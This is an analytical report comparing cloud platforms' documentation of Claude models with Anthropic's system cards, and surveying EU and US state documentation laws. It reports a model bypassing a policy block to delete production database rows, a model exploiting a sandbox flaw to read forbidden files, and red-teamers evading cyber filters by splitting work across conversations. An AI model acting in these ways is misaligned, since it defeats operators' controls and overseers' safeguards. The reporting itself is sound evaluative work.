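On its page for Claude Opus 4.5, AWS links to Anthropic's card in a sentence after the model's description. The Opus 5 page lacks that sentence, and the link appears neither elsewhere on the page in August nor in the text of the November copy. AWS gives no reason. Someone may have forgotten the sentence, or AWS may have dropped it from its pages on newer models. Comparing two pages isn't enough to tell which.

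AWS makes the omission worse by calling its own page a model card. In its rules on retiring models, it tells customers to "review the model card" before they use a model, meaning the Bedrock page. A customer who does this for Opus 5 finds no mention of another card and can reasonably think there is nothing more to read. Google Cloud's "View model card in Model Garden" button leads to Google's own card, which may contain more than the documentation page but isn't Anthropic's report.

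Adding the link would be easy. Google already refers its customers to Anthropic's documentation for the limits on images and PDFs, and Microsoft refers its own to Anthropic's privacy policy.

In a May 19, 2026 copy of its guide to using Claude on Foundry, Microsoft pointed customers to safety evaluations for all eight Claude models it then offered. It also warned that Foundry has no built-in content filtering for Claude at deployment, so customers have to set up their own. The catalogue page for Opus 5 includes neither the warning nor the pointer to safety evaluations.

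The guide predates Opus 5, and Microsoft may have added the model later. On the catalogue page, Microsoft invites customers to learn how to deploy Anthropic's models, so the card could be two clicks away. But by June 12, Microsoft had an overview of the Claude models, with advice on good practice, and separate deployment instructions. A customer who followed the instructions might never open the overview.

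### More answers, and more wrong ones

One of the weaknesses that a customer could miss is a higher rate of false claims. Anthropic tested Opus 5's factual knowledge on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics. The model has to answer from memory, without searching the web, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The overall result is

net score = share correct − share incorrect.

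Opus 5 scored 0.49, which is better than Opus 4.8 but worse than the two Mythos models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points of all questions. If they are, then out of every 100 questions, Opus 5 got 11 more right and 6 more wrong than Opus 4.8, and abstained on 17 fewer.

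Whether that is an improvement depends on what a wrong answer costs. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, the change is worthwhile only when

11 > 6*k*, so *k* < 1.83.

Someone brainstorming with the model would probably be well below that limit, but a law firm could easily be above it and might be better off with a model that abstains more often.

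The problem may be smaller in applications that give the model something to check. In a test with flawed datasets or faulty analysis code, Opus 5 spotted the error every time. It also scored close to the maximum on a test of whether it consults the documentation before running an unfamiliar command.

Pilot users inside and outside Anthropic complained that Claude Opus 5 made overconfident claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and later took them back. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment chapter. According to its review, the draft understated internal measurements of this behaviour, and Anthropic revised the chapter in response. The published section on pilot users' reports still has no figure for the behaviour, so customers can't tell how common it is.

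The higher rate of false claims appears in the card's summary on page 3, but not on the cloud platforms' pages on Opus 5. Google Cloud recommends the model for work "from deep research and analysis to finished deliverables", where a warning about unsupported claims would be relevant.

### Getting stuck on long tasks

Opus 5 also tends to check its own work so exhaustively that it sometimes runs out of time, as it did in the protein-design attempts. Anthropic's internal pilot users similarly saw it keep verifying answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings, which let the model work longer on a problem. External users found that it could do worse at higher effort and sometimes did less than they had asked.

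These reports are informal, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the loops occur. It measured some of Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in coding agents and long knowledge-work projects, so the platforms have good grounds for recommending Opus 5 for such work. But customers who pay by the token also pay for the unnecessary checking, and they may raise the effort setting for hard tasks, which could make the problem worse.

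All three platforms advertise the model for this kind of long-running work. AWS describes it as "powering long-running agents", Microsoft recommends it for "long-horizon coding", and Google mentions "multi-day autonomous sessions" and twice promises "minimal oversight". None of them mentions the loops. AWS comes closest, explaining that the model's thinking is on by default and that switching it off limits the effort setting, but it doesn't tell customers that a higher effort setting can be counterproductive.

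A link to the card might not have helped much. Anthropic describes the loops on page 26, in its conclusions on biological and chemical risks, and on page 81, among the pilot users' reports, but not in the executive summary. A company building a coding agent has no obvious reason to read about biological weapons, so it could easily find the higher rate of false claims and miss the loops. Anthropic's summary should include any weakness that affects ordinary work.

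Google's promise of minimal oversight needs another qualification, which matters to anyone who plans to leave the model unsupervised with a live database. In one task that Anthropic analysed, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a production database table, and the model used a workaround without asking. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, although the user had not. Anthropic chose the cases it analysed because its monitoring had flagged them, and most came from an early snapshot, so they can't show how often the released model does this.

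### Why the retirement dates differ

Google Cloud won't retire Opus 5 before January 24, 2027, while AWS promises to keep it until at least July 24, 2027. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* explains that partners who operate their own platforms set their own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. The Google and AWS dates are both minimums, so Google could keep the model longer than AWS does.

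The name of the cloud isn't always enough to tell a customer which schedule applies. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, in a copy of August 5, 2026, Anthropic's dates cover these services:

- its own API
- Claude Platform on AWS
- the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages
- Microsoft Foundry

Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own schedules. An AWS customer therefore has to know whether it uses Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. A Google customer has to know who manages its service, but Google doesn't make this distinction on its Opus 5 page. Foundry customers need Anthropic's list, because Microsoft gives no date on its catalogue page.

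AWS's two copies differ for another reason. The August copy had "N/A" for the date, but AWS's general rule for models launched before September 7 already guaranteed 12 months on Bedrock, which leads to the same date of July 24, 2027. Customers had to find that rule and calculate the date themselves. The November copy gives the date, a promise of at least six months' notice, and the name of the policy that applies. AWS probably added these when it changed its lifecycle rules in September, and not just for European customers. A few lines further down, the page still has "Model EOL date: N/A", presumably because AWS hasn't scheduled the actual retirement, and a reader who sees only that line would miss the guarantee.

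Google will probably keep Opus 5 available longer than its stated minimum. Google Cloud's shutdown list, *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, shows that customers of Claude 3 Haiku got six months' notice, from February 23 to August 23, 2026. Google would have had to announce Opus 5's retirement on the day it was released to give the same notice before January 24, 2027. It still listed the model as generally available on October 26, so six months' notice from then would run to late April 2027. But one earlier model is weak evidence, and a company that runs the same product on both clouds would be wise to plan for January.

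AWS could also give its six months' notice on January 24 and retire the model on the earliest date allowed. A Bedrock customer might therefore have to start looking for a replacement well before July.

### Errors that need correcting

The "Version 2" label on Microsoft's page refers to where the model runs, so it does not contradict the other companies, which mention no second version. Version 1 runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and Version 2 on Azure's. In July, Version 2 lacked some features, including web search and structured outputs, so a customer who chose it thinking it was a newer and better model could have lost a feature their product needed.

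Other statements are wrong or out of date. In November, AWS still called Opus 5 "Anthropic's most advanced Opus model", although Anthropic had published its card for Opus 5.5 in September. The phrase was accurate at launch, and AWS had since changed other parts of the page, for instance to add an option that keeps requests within India.

Microsoft's clearest mistake is in its quick facts, which list the model's output as "text, image, code". Anthropic says Opus 5 produces only text, and AWS and Google agree. Code is a kind of text, so only "image" is wrong. Microsoft correctly explains further up the same page that the model can read images and returns text, but a customer who reads only the quick facts could choose Opus 5 for a product that has to generate images.

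## Whether the documents describe the model a customer is served

The results in a developer's system card may not apply to the model a customer uses through a cloud platform. The developer tested particular snapshots with particular safeguards. The platform may serve a different version or apply different filters, and the customer's application supplies its own system prompt. Whoever runs the servers also affects how closely use is monitored, what data is kept and the numerical precision at which the model runs.

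### Who runs Claude on each cloud

AWS runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* (copy of November 25, 2026) states that Anthropic staff have no access to the infrastructure that produces the answers there. AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles login, access controls and billing. Anthropic also runs the model on Microsoft Foundry. According to Microsoft, Anthropic processes the data there and provides the service-level agreement, a commitment to how reliable the service will be.

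Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* cover who processes the data in the two AWS services:

| Service | Who runs the model | On whose infrastructure | Who processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
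| Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

A Claude model bought through Azure may run on Anthropic's infrastructure instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, in a copy of November 26, 2026, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure, so Claude Fable 5.2 runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. A model with both options runs on Azure by default. Anthropic's code execution tool and its newer web search tools don't work on Azure, and requests that use them fail with an error. To reproduce a card's result for an agent that used those tools, a customer has to switch to Anthropic's hosting or supply its own tools.

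### Which version answers

A tester may have had a different version of the model from the one on sale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. In a test for danger, overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it, but a buyer who relies on the result to judge the product's quality could expect too much.

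The identifier in a customer's code doesn't always show which version of a model is being served. On Bedrock, the identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the date 20251101, but the one for Fable 5.2 is "anthropic.claude-fable-5-2", according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* in a copy of November 28. An identifier without a date may still refer to one fixed snapshot, but the customer has to confirm that elsewhere. On Foundry, customers can name a deployment themselves and use that name in their code, and someone who later inherits the code can't tell from a name like "my-claude-deployment" which model's card to read.

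A requirement to keep requests within a region can also force a customer onto another model. Fable 5.2 has worldwide and US routing on Bedrock but no EU-only option. A European company with that requirement has to choose another model, such as Opus 4.6, and needs that model's card instead.

### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with strict filters on cybersecurity and biology, and gives vetted organizations direct access to Mythos with looser filters. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the newest pair, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

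In the 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on Firefox bugs that Mozilla has since patched. Anthropic ran this and its other tests of cyber capability on Mythos with the safeguards off. That is the right way to find out how dangerous the underlying model is, but the results don't describe what a Fable customer gets.

Fable's cybersecurity filter screens all traffic with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the filter blocks them. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked requests. The filter fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them and published no separate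 results. The figure "98% on Firefox exploits" therefore describes Fable 5.1's weights without the filter that customers' requests go through.

The switch to the older model doesn't happen automatically on every cloud. Anthropic's guides to Bedrock and Foundry list server-side fallback as unsupported and tell customers to build the fallback into their own software. A flagged request may therefore get a weaker answer on claude.ai but no answer in a cloud customer's product, which might well be worse for a company that uses Fable to review security alerts.

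It is also unclear whether the filters are the same on every platform. On Foundry, Anthropic's stored operational data includes scores from its safety classifiers, so some screening takes place there. Neither of the two November guides to Bedrock describes Anthropic's filters. The advice about fallback implies that Claude can refuse a request on Bedrock, but a customer can't learn from the guides whether the filter is the one Anthropic tested. The customer can't rebuild it either, because a probe needs access to the model's internals. The platforms' own filters, such as Bedrock's Guardrails, are separate, and Anthropic's results don't cover them.

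Filters also change between versions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Anthropic measured this in its own products (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork). A biotechnology company on Bedrock sends a very different mix of requests, so it could see far more blocks.

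A result for one variant sometimes supports a conclusion about the other. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. The inference is reasonable for answers that the shared model writes, but it doesn't cover answers that Opus 4.8 writes in its place.

Readers therefore depend on careful labels, which Anthropic doesn't always provide. In the introduction to the 5.1 card, it promises that each section will state which variant it evaluated. In the chapter on harmful requests, it uses the names interchangeably unless it distinguishes them, in which case "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai. The tables that follow put both sets of results in a row called "Fable 5.1". The column headings show which is which, but someone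 who copies a single figure into a presentation will probably lose that information. Anthropic had already mixed up the two names on figures in the June card. Each result should have the variant, the safeguards and the system prompt next to it.

### The default system prompt

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once through the API without a system prompt and once with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt. It counted a response as harmless if it did not help with the harm:

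| Model | Harmless responses, API without a system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

With the claude.ai prompt, the share of harmful responses from Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API but better on claude.ai, so a buyer can't tell which model is safer without knowing how the company will use it.

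The API figure looks worse than it is because Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but then explained how to inject more safely. But the prompt also improved long conversations about child safety, raising the share with appropriate behaviour throughout from 84% to 100%. It increased refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects only slightly, from none on the API to 0.34% on claude.ai for Fable 5.1.

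Neither column exactly describes a cloud customer's product, because Anthropic ran both tests without its additional production safeguards and the customer writes its own system prompt. The API column is the better starting point, since Bedrock and Foundry endpoints don't include the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages API developers to add safety instructions.

### Monitoring and data retention

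On Bedrock, AWS's rules govern what happens to customers' data. Customers can log their prompts and the model's answers, and Anthropic says in a July 28, 2026 copy of its documentation that turning on this log gives neither AWS nor Anthropic access to the content. Anthropic recommends keeping the log for at least 30 days to look for misuse, so much of the monitoring on Bedrock is up to the customer.

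On Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems can flag content and keep it for Anthropic to review. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged data could leave Azure even when the model ran there, and that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude. It quoted someone whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because of the data arrangements. By November 26, Anthropic was storing retained content, including flagged content, on Azure for models hosted there. This change may satisfy some customers, but probably not the bank, because Anthropic can still review the content and the only data zone is still in the US.

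Data retention rules may also differ for the strongest models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5 and future models at least as capable. Tech Monitor reports that Claude customers on Foundry can get zero data retention for sensitive work. Both can be true if the zero-retention offer excludes the strongest models, so a customer who needs it should get written confirmation that it covers the exact model they plan to use.

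Less monitoring protects privacy, but it may also weaken the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by combining Fable's answers with help from a weaker model. In one of those sessions, they had Fable write harmless-looking components in separate conversations. This is hard to catch with a filter that checks one conversation at a time. Someone who reviews the account's history might catch it, but only if a company keeps that history and has permission to look at it.

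### Reduced numerical precision

A host can save memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits. For example, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version usually costs less to run, but rounding the weights slightly changes the scores the model uses to choose each token. Most choices stay the same, though rounding can change the choice when two tokens have nearly equal scores. One different token early in a long calculation can lead to a different answer.

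Anthropic's guides to Bedrock and Foundry don't give the numerical precision at which either service runs Claude or compare Claude's answers on the two. Customers can't check whether the services differ, though these omissions aren't evidence that they do.

The problem is greater for open-weight models, because any number of hosts can offer the same weights, each with its own choice of precision and software, and the developer's card can't describe every setup. A host can also format conversations wrongly or mishandle tool calls, which may do more damage than reduced precision. Speed is a poor clue to precision, since a host can also make a model faster by using more hardware. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, and this alone doesn't suggest that it reduces precision.

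### Comparing two endpoints

Two endpoints that serve the same model will still give different answers, because models normally generate text partly at random. To check whether two endpoints serve the same model, a customer therefore needs many answers from each and a way to tell a real difference from chance.

Suppose a customer sends 200 harmful requests to each of two endpoints and gets 11 harmful responses from one and 1 from the other, roughly as expected from Fable 5.1's two rates above. If the endpoints were identical, chance alone would determine which one each harmful response came from. When a computer randomly divides all 400 responses into two groups of 200, thousands of times, the harmful responses split 11 to 1 or more unevenly only about 0.6% of the time, so the endpoints probably do differ.

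The same method works for whole texts. The customer chooses a measure of how similar two answers are, then checks whether answers from different endpoints are less alike than answers from the same one. If randomly shuffling the answers between the endpoints rarely produces as large a gap, the endpoints differ in some way.

The test can't show what differs. In the example, a system prompt alone could explain the result, so the customer has to keep the prompt and all other settings the same before attributing the difference to the host. The reference can be the developer's own API for a closed model, or the published weights for an open-weight model if the customer has the hardware to run them.

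Small differences take many requests to detect. A customer would need to send about 8,600 requests to each endpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmless responses from 94.67% to 93.67%, at the usual 5% significance level. If a test with 200 requests finds no difference, the customer can rule out a large difference but not a small one. The host could also change its settings after the test, which could make the result outdated.

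### "Blueprints of Trust"

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Blueprints of Trust* that most system cards describe the model and leave out almost everything around it, including the servers, caches, databases, filters and logs, along with their access controls and security updates. For an assistant that answers questions from a company's files, the greatest risk may be a database that lets the wrong employee retrieve a document. A card about the model would not help with that risk, or with information leaking from a cache that kept it too long.

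A paper by Red Hat employees proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card, modeled on the way software companies track security flaws. The card describes the system's components, where the model runs, the known hazards and the safeguards against each one, and every hazard gets an identifier. In the paper's example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company records the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, changes the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the hazard and both fixes listed in its history.

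Software would generate most of the card automatically each time the company builds or updates the system, in a format that other software can read. A customer's own tools could then block an update if, say, it had an older filter than the version it replaced. This automation is the best part of the proposal, because people often forget to update documents by hand, as the errors on the cloud platforms' pages show. An automatic record would also reveal a changed filter even when the model's name stayed the same.

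The proposal is weaker on how a model is served. Sidhpurwala and colleagues make the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and the hosting platform optional entries, so that vendors can withhold sensitive information. A company could therefore follow the format and still leave out much of what they criticize others for omitting. The listed entries don't include numerical precision. A downstream provider couldn't fill in the details of Bedrock's servers unless AWS supplied them. Until a central body exists, each company would assign its own hazard numbers, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could cause overlaps and confusion.

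Some of the criticism applies less to newer cards. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic describes its two-step filter and reports that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it shouldn't have reached. But Anthropic can't document each customer's databases and system prompts. It would be most practical for the developer, the platform and the downstream provider each to document the part of the system it controls and link to the others' documents.

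### Which results carry over

The weaknesses reported in a developer's card are usually more likely to hold on other hosts than the good results are. A weakness that comes from the weights, such as stating errors confidently, will probably appear on every host. A good safety result may depend on a filter or system prompt that other hosts don't use.

| Result in the developer's card | Does it apply at a cloud endpoint? |
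|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff and other facts about training | Yes, for the same version |
| Dangerous capabilities with safeguards off | Yes, as a guide to what the underlying model can do, but not to what a filtered variant such as Fable will do |
| Accuracy on questions that need no tools | Probably, at the same settings and similar precision; a small sample can reveal a large problem |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Retest with the product's own system prompt and filters |
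| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection with safeguards on | Retest, unless the platform confirms that it uses the same safeguards |
| Performance as an agent | Retest with the tools and permissions the product will use |

Customers should repeat the tests when the filters or the system prompt change, even if the identifier doesn't. They can't test monitoring or data retention from outside, so they have to rely on the contract for both.

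## What laws and purchasing rules require each party to document

Customers can't learn everything about a model by testing it, and developers' model cards omit much of what testing can't reveal. The EU and three US states now legally require developers to document some of this information, and US federal agencies must request certain documents when they buy a language model. A cloud platform that only resells a model has few documentation duties under any of these rules.

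| Rule | Who must write | For whom | By when | Would a system card do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation | The model's provider | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | When the model goes on the EU market | Only in part |
| EU: information for companies that build on the model | The model's provider | Those companies | When the model goes on the EU market | Only in part |
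| EU: summary of training content | The model's provider | The public | Article 53 names no day | No, it has its own template |
| California: transparency report | The developer | The public | At release or earlier, since January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| New York: transparency report | The developer | The public | At release or earlier, from January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois: transparency report | The developer | The public | At release or earlier; yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, if the risk summaries are machine-readable |
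| US federal purchasing | The vendor, mostly with the developer's documents | The agency that is buying | When the agency asks for offers | Yes, for one of four items |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is normally the developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of July 27, 2026. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results, and must share it on request with national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of these documents the public has a right to see.

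A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence, with public weights and architecture, must publish the summary but can skip the other two documents. This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* puts the initial threshold at 10²⁵ calculations in training, so an open-weight frontier model would probably exceed it.

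In the same comparison of eight policy frameworks, Partnership on AI found that most had little detail on what each document should contain. The EU has since become much more specific. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each field has tick boxes that show who gets the answer:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
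|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy; intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad sources of the training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
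| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training steps and the reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest input and output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware, software and instructions for building on the model | No | No | Yes |

A downstream provider can therefore learn that a developer trained its model on web pages and synthetic data, but not which languages the data covers, even though the provider may find that information more useful than a regulator would.

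The range for parameters won't help much with the largest models either. Its top bracket is "over 1 trillion", so developers tick the same box for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters as for one with 10 trillion. *Annex XII* of the Act, which lists what downstream providers must receive, includes "the architecture and number of parameters". A downstream provider could argue that it is owed the actual number, and the developer could reply that the number is a trade secret protected by Article 53.

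Neither the form nor Annex XII has an entry for test results or known weaknesses. A company that wants to know how often a model makes things up has to rely on the general duty to explain the model's limitations. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has each signatory publish contact details for such requests. It gives the signatory 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, to answer questions the company needs answered to understand the model or comply with the Act.

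Much of the form never appears in a public card because the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. Signatories give downstream providers their part without being asked, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office must request its part, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. It could easily supervise a model for months without seeing the completed form. Signatories keep old versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office can later check what a developer had written at launch.

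Publishing reports in the EU's format is possible, at least for companies that already work in the open. According to the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, Hugging Face and some others did so as soon as the Code came out.

The September 9, 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced that it would not sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way.

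The AI Office could begin enforcing these rules for new models in August 2026 and can enforce them for existing models from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Existing models are those already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, so everything the large developers released in 2026 counts as new.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Attorney General enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

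Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer has to publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

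A large developer also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It may put all of this in a system card or model card, but it has to publish any missing item elsewhere. For example, a 200-page report that doesn't list the supported languages would not be enough on its own.

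The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) requires almost the same report in almost the same words, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both states also accept a system card.

All three laws are mainly about disasters. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Claude Opus 5's higher rate of false claims and its tendency to check endlessly fall far below this threshold, so Anthropic could have left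 both out and still met the requirements on risk. The laws also don't require the report to include training data, parameter counts or computing power. Since computing power determines whether a model is covered, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a smaller model's developer should have published a report.

New York and Illinois define deploying a model as making it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In a staged launch, a preview for selected paying customers would therefore usually count as deployment, and the card would be due on the first day. Giving the model to a cloud platform for resale might also count.

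Developers have more freedom with updates. They must produce a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides when a change is substantial. In all three states, developers can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

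Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois exempt these assessments from their freedom of information laws, so regulators will have some information about internal models that the public probably won't see.

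The laws do give the text of a system card more legal weight. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. In New York, a large developer risks a civil penalty if it breaks this rule, fails to publish a compliant report, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for them, but a public lawsuit over a system card would be embarrassing.

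Illinois goes further by requiring summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. The clause that accepts system cards covers the content of the report but doesn't mention its format, and the Act doesn't define "machine-readable". A developer that publishes only a long PDF therefore risks violating the Act.

The larger addition is an independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report,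 the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

The auditor judges whether the company substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, not whether the model is safe. The section the auditor must check also bans misleading statements, so a competent auditor should compare the card's claims about catastrophic risk with the company's own results, which no outside reader of a card can do today.

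### What US federal agencies ask for

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructs federal agencies on buying large language models. Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees spending and purchasing, issued it as memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI", under which the models agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. National security systems are exempt.

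An agency has to request four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- material that helps people use the model properly, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers

Nobody has to publish any of this, though most of it is usually public. A system card meets the second request, but little of a typical card relates to the memorandum's purpose. The most relevant results in the Opus 5 card may be those on factual questions, because under the memorandum, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is lacking.

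If an agency needs more, for instance because the public will use the model, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and the methods behind them. It can also ask which training took place abroad and what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding very sensitive data such as the model's weights. They should make their documentation requirements material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem.

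Vought recognizes that agencies often buy models through resellers, integrators and platforms, which may have less information than the developer. How much information an agency gets therefore depends partly on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the reseller. The memorandum leaves it to agencies to account for this, which seems realistic but also gives a reseller an easy excuse for providing less.

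A critic in Lawfare wants meaningful transparency about where vendors' data came from, how they trained and tested their systems, and which safeguards they use. The four basic documents don't guarantee this, because the memorandum only describes what cards "often" include. The critic also reports that a coalition of civil society groups warned the Office of Management and Budget that buying Grok would violate the executive order. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless the office extends it.

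### Where a cloud platform stands

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a developer's duties for the models they train. All three signed the EU Code, so they should have the documentation it calls for on each of their general-purpose models on the EU market. The US state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A low-cost model such as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite may well be under that threshold. If so, Amazon publishes its service card by choice.

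A platform that only resells a model has far fewer duties. Article 53 requires nothing from a company that merely hosts another company's model. New York defines a developer as someone who trained the model or started to, which excludes companies that only host, license or deploy other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One New York penalty clause, on disclosure statements (filings on ownership and contacts), probably doesn't apply to hosts either. It refers to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current statement, but only large developers have to file one.

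The platforms' thin pages on Opus 5 therefore meet the documentation requirements in these rules. AWS can omit the link to Anthropic's system card, and Microsoft can omit the release date.

A federal buyer can demand more. The memorandum describes the cards as material from the model's developer, often including a training summary, known risks and benchmark scores. AWS's "model card" for Opus 5 contains none of these, so AWS would have to pass on Anthropic's card. At the enhanced level, an agency can ask a vendor that didn't develop the model which filters, system prompts or fine-tuning it has added. For example, an agency could ask Microsoft about its fixed safety prompt for Grok 4.1. Of these rules, only the memorandum specifically addresses what a reseller has added to someone else's model.

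A platform's documentation duties are less clear when it modifies a model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the Code, it then has to document only its own change, and the form has a field for the name of the original model. The Code refers companies to the Commission's guidelines on when a change makes them a provider. A filter in front of the model seems unlikely to count as such a change, because it leaves the model unchanged.

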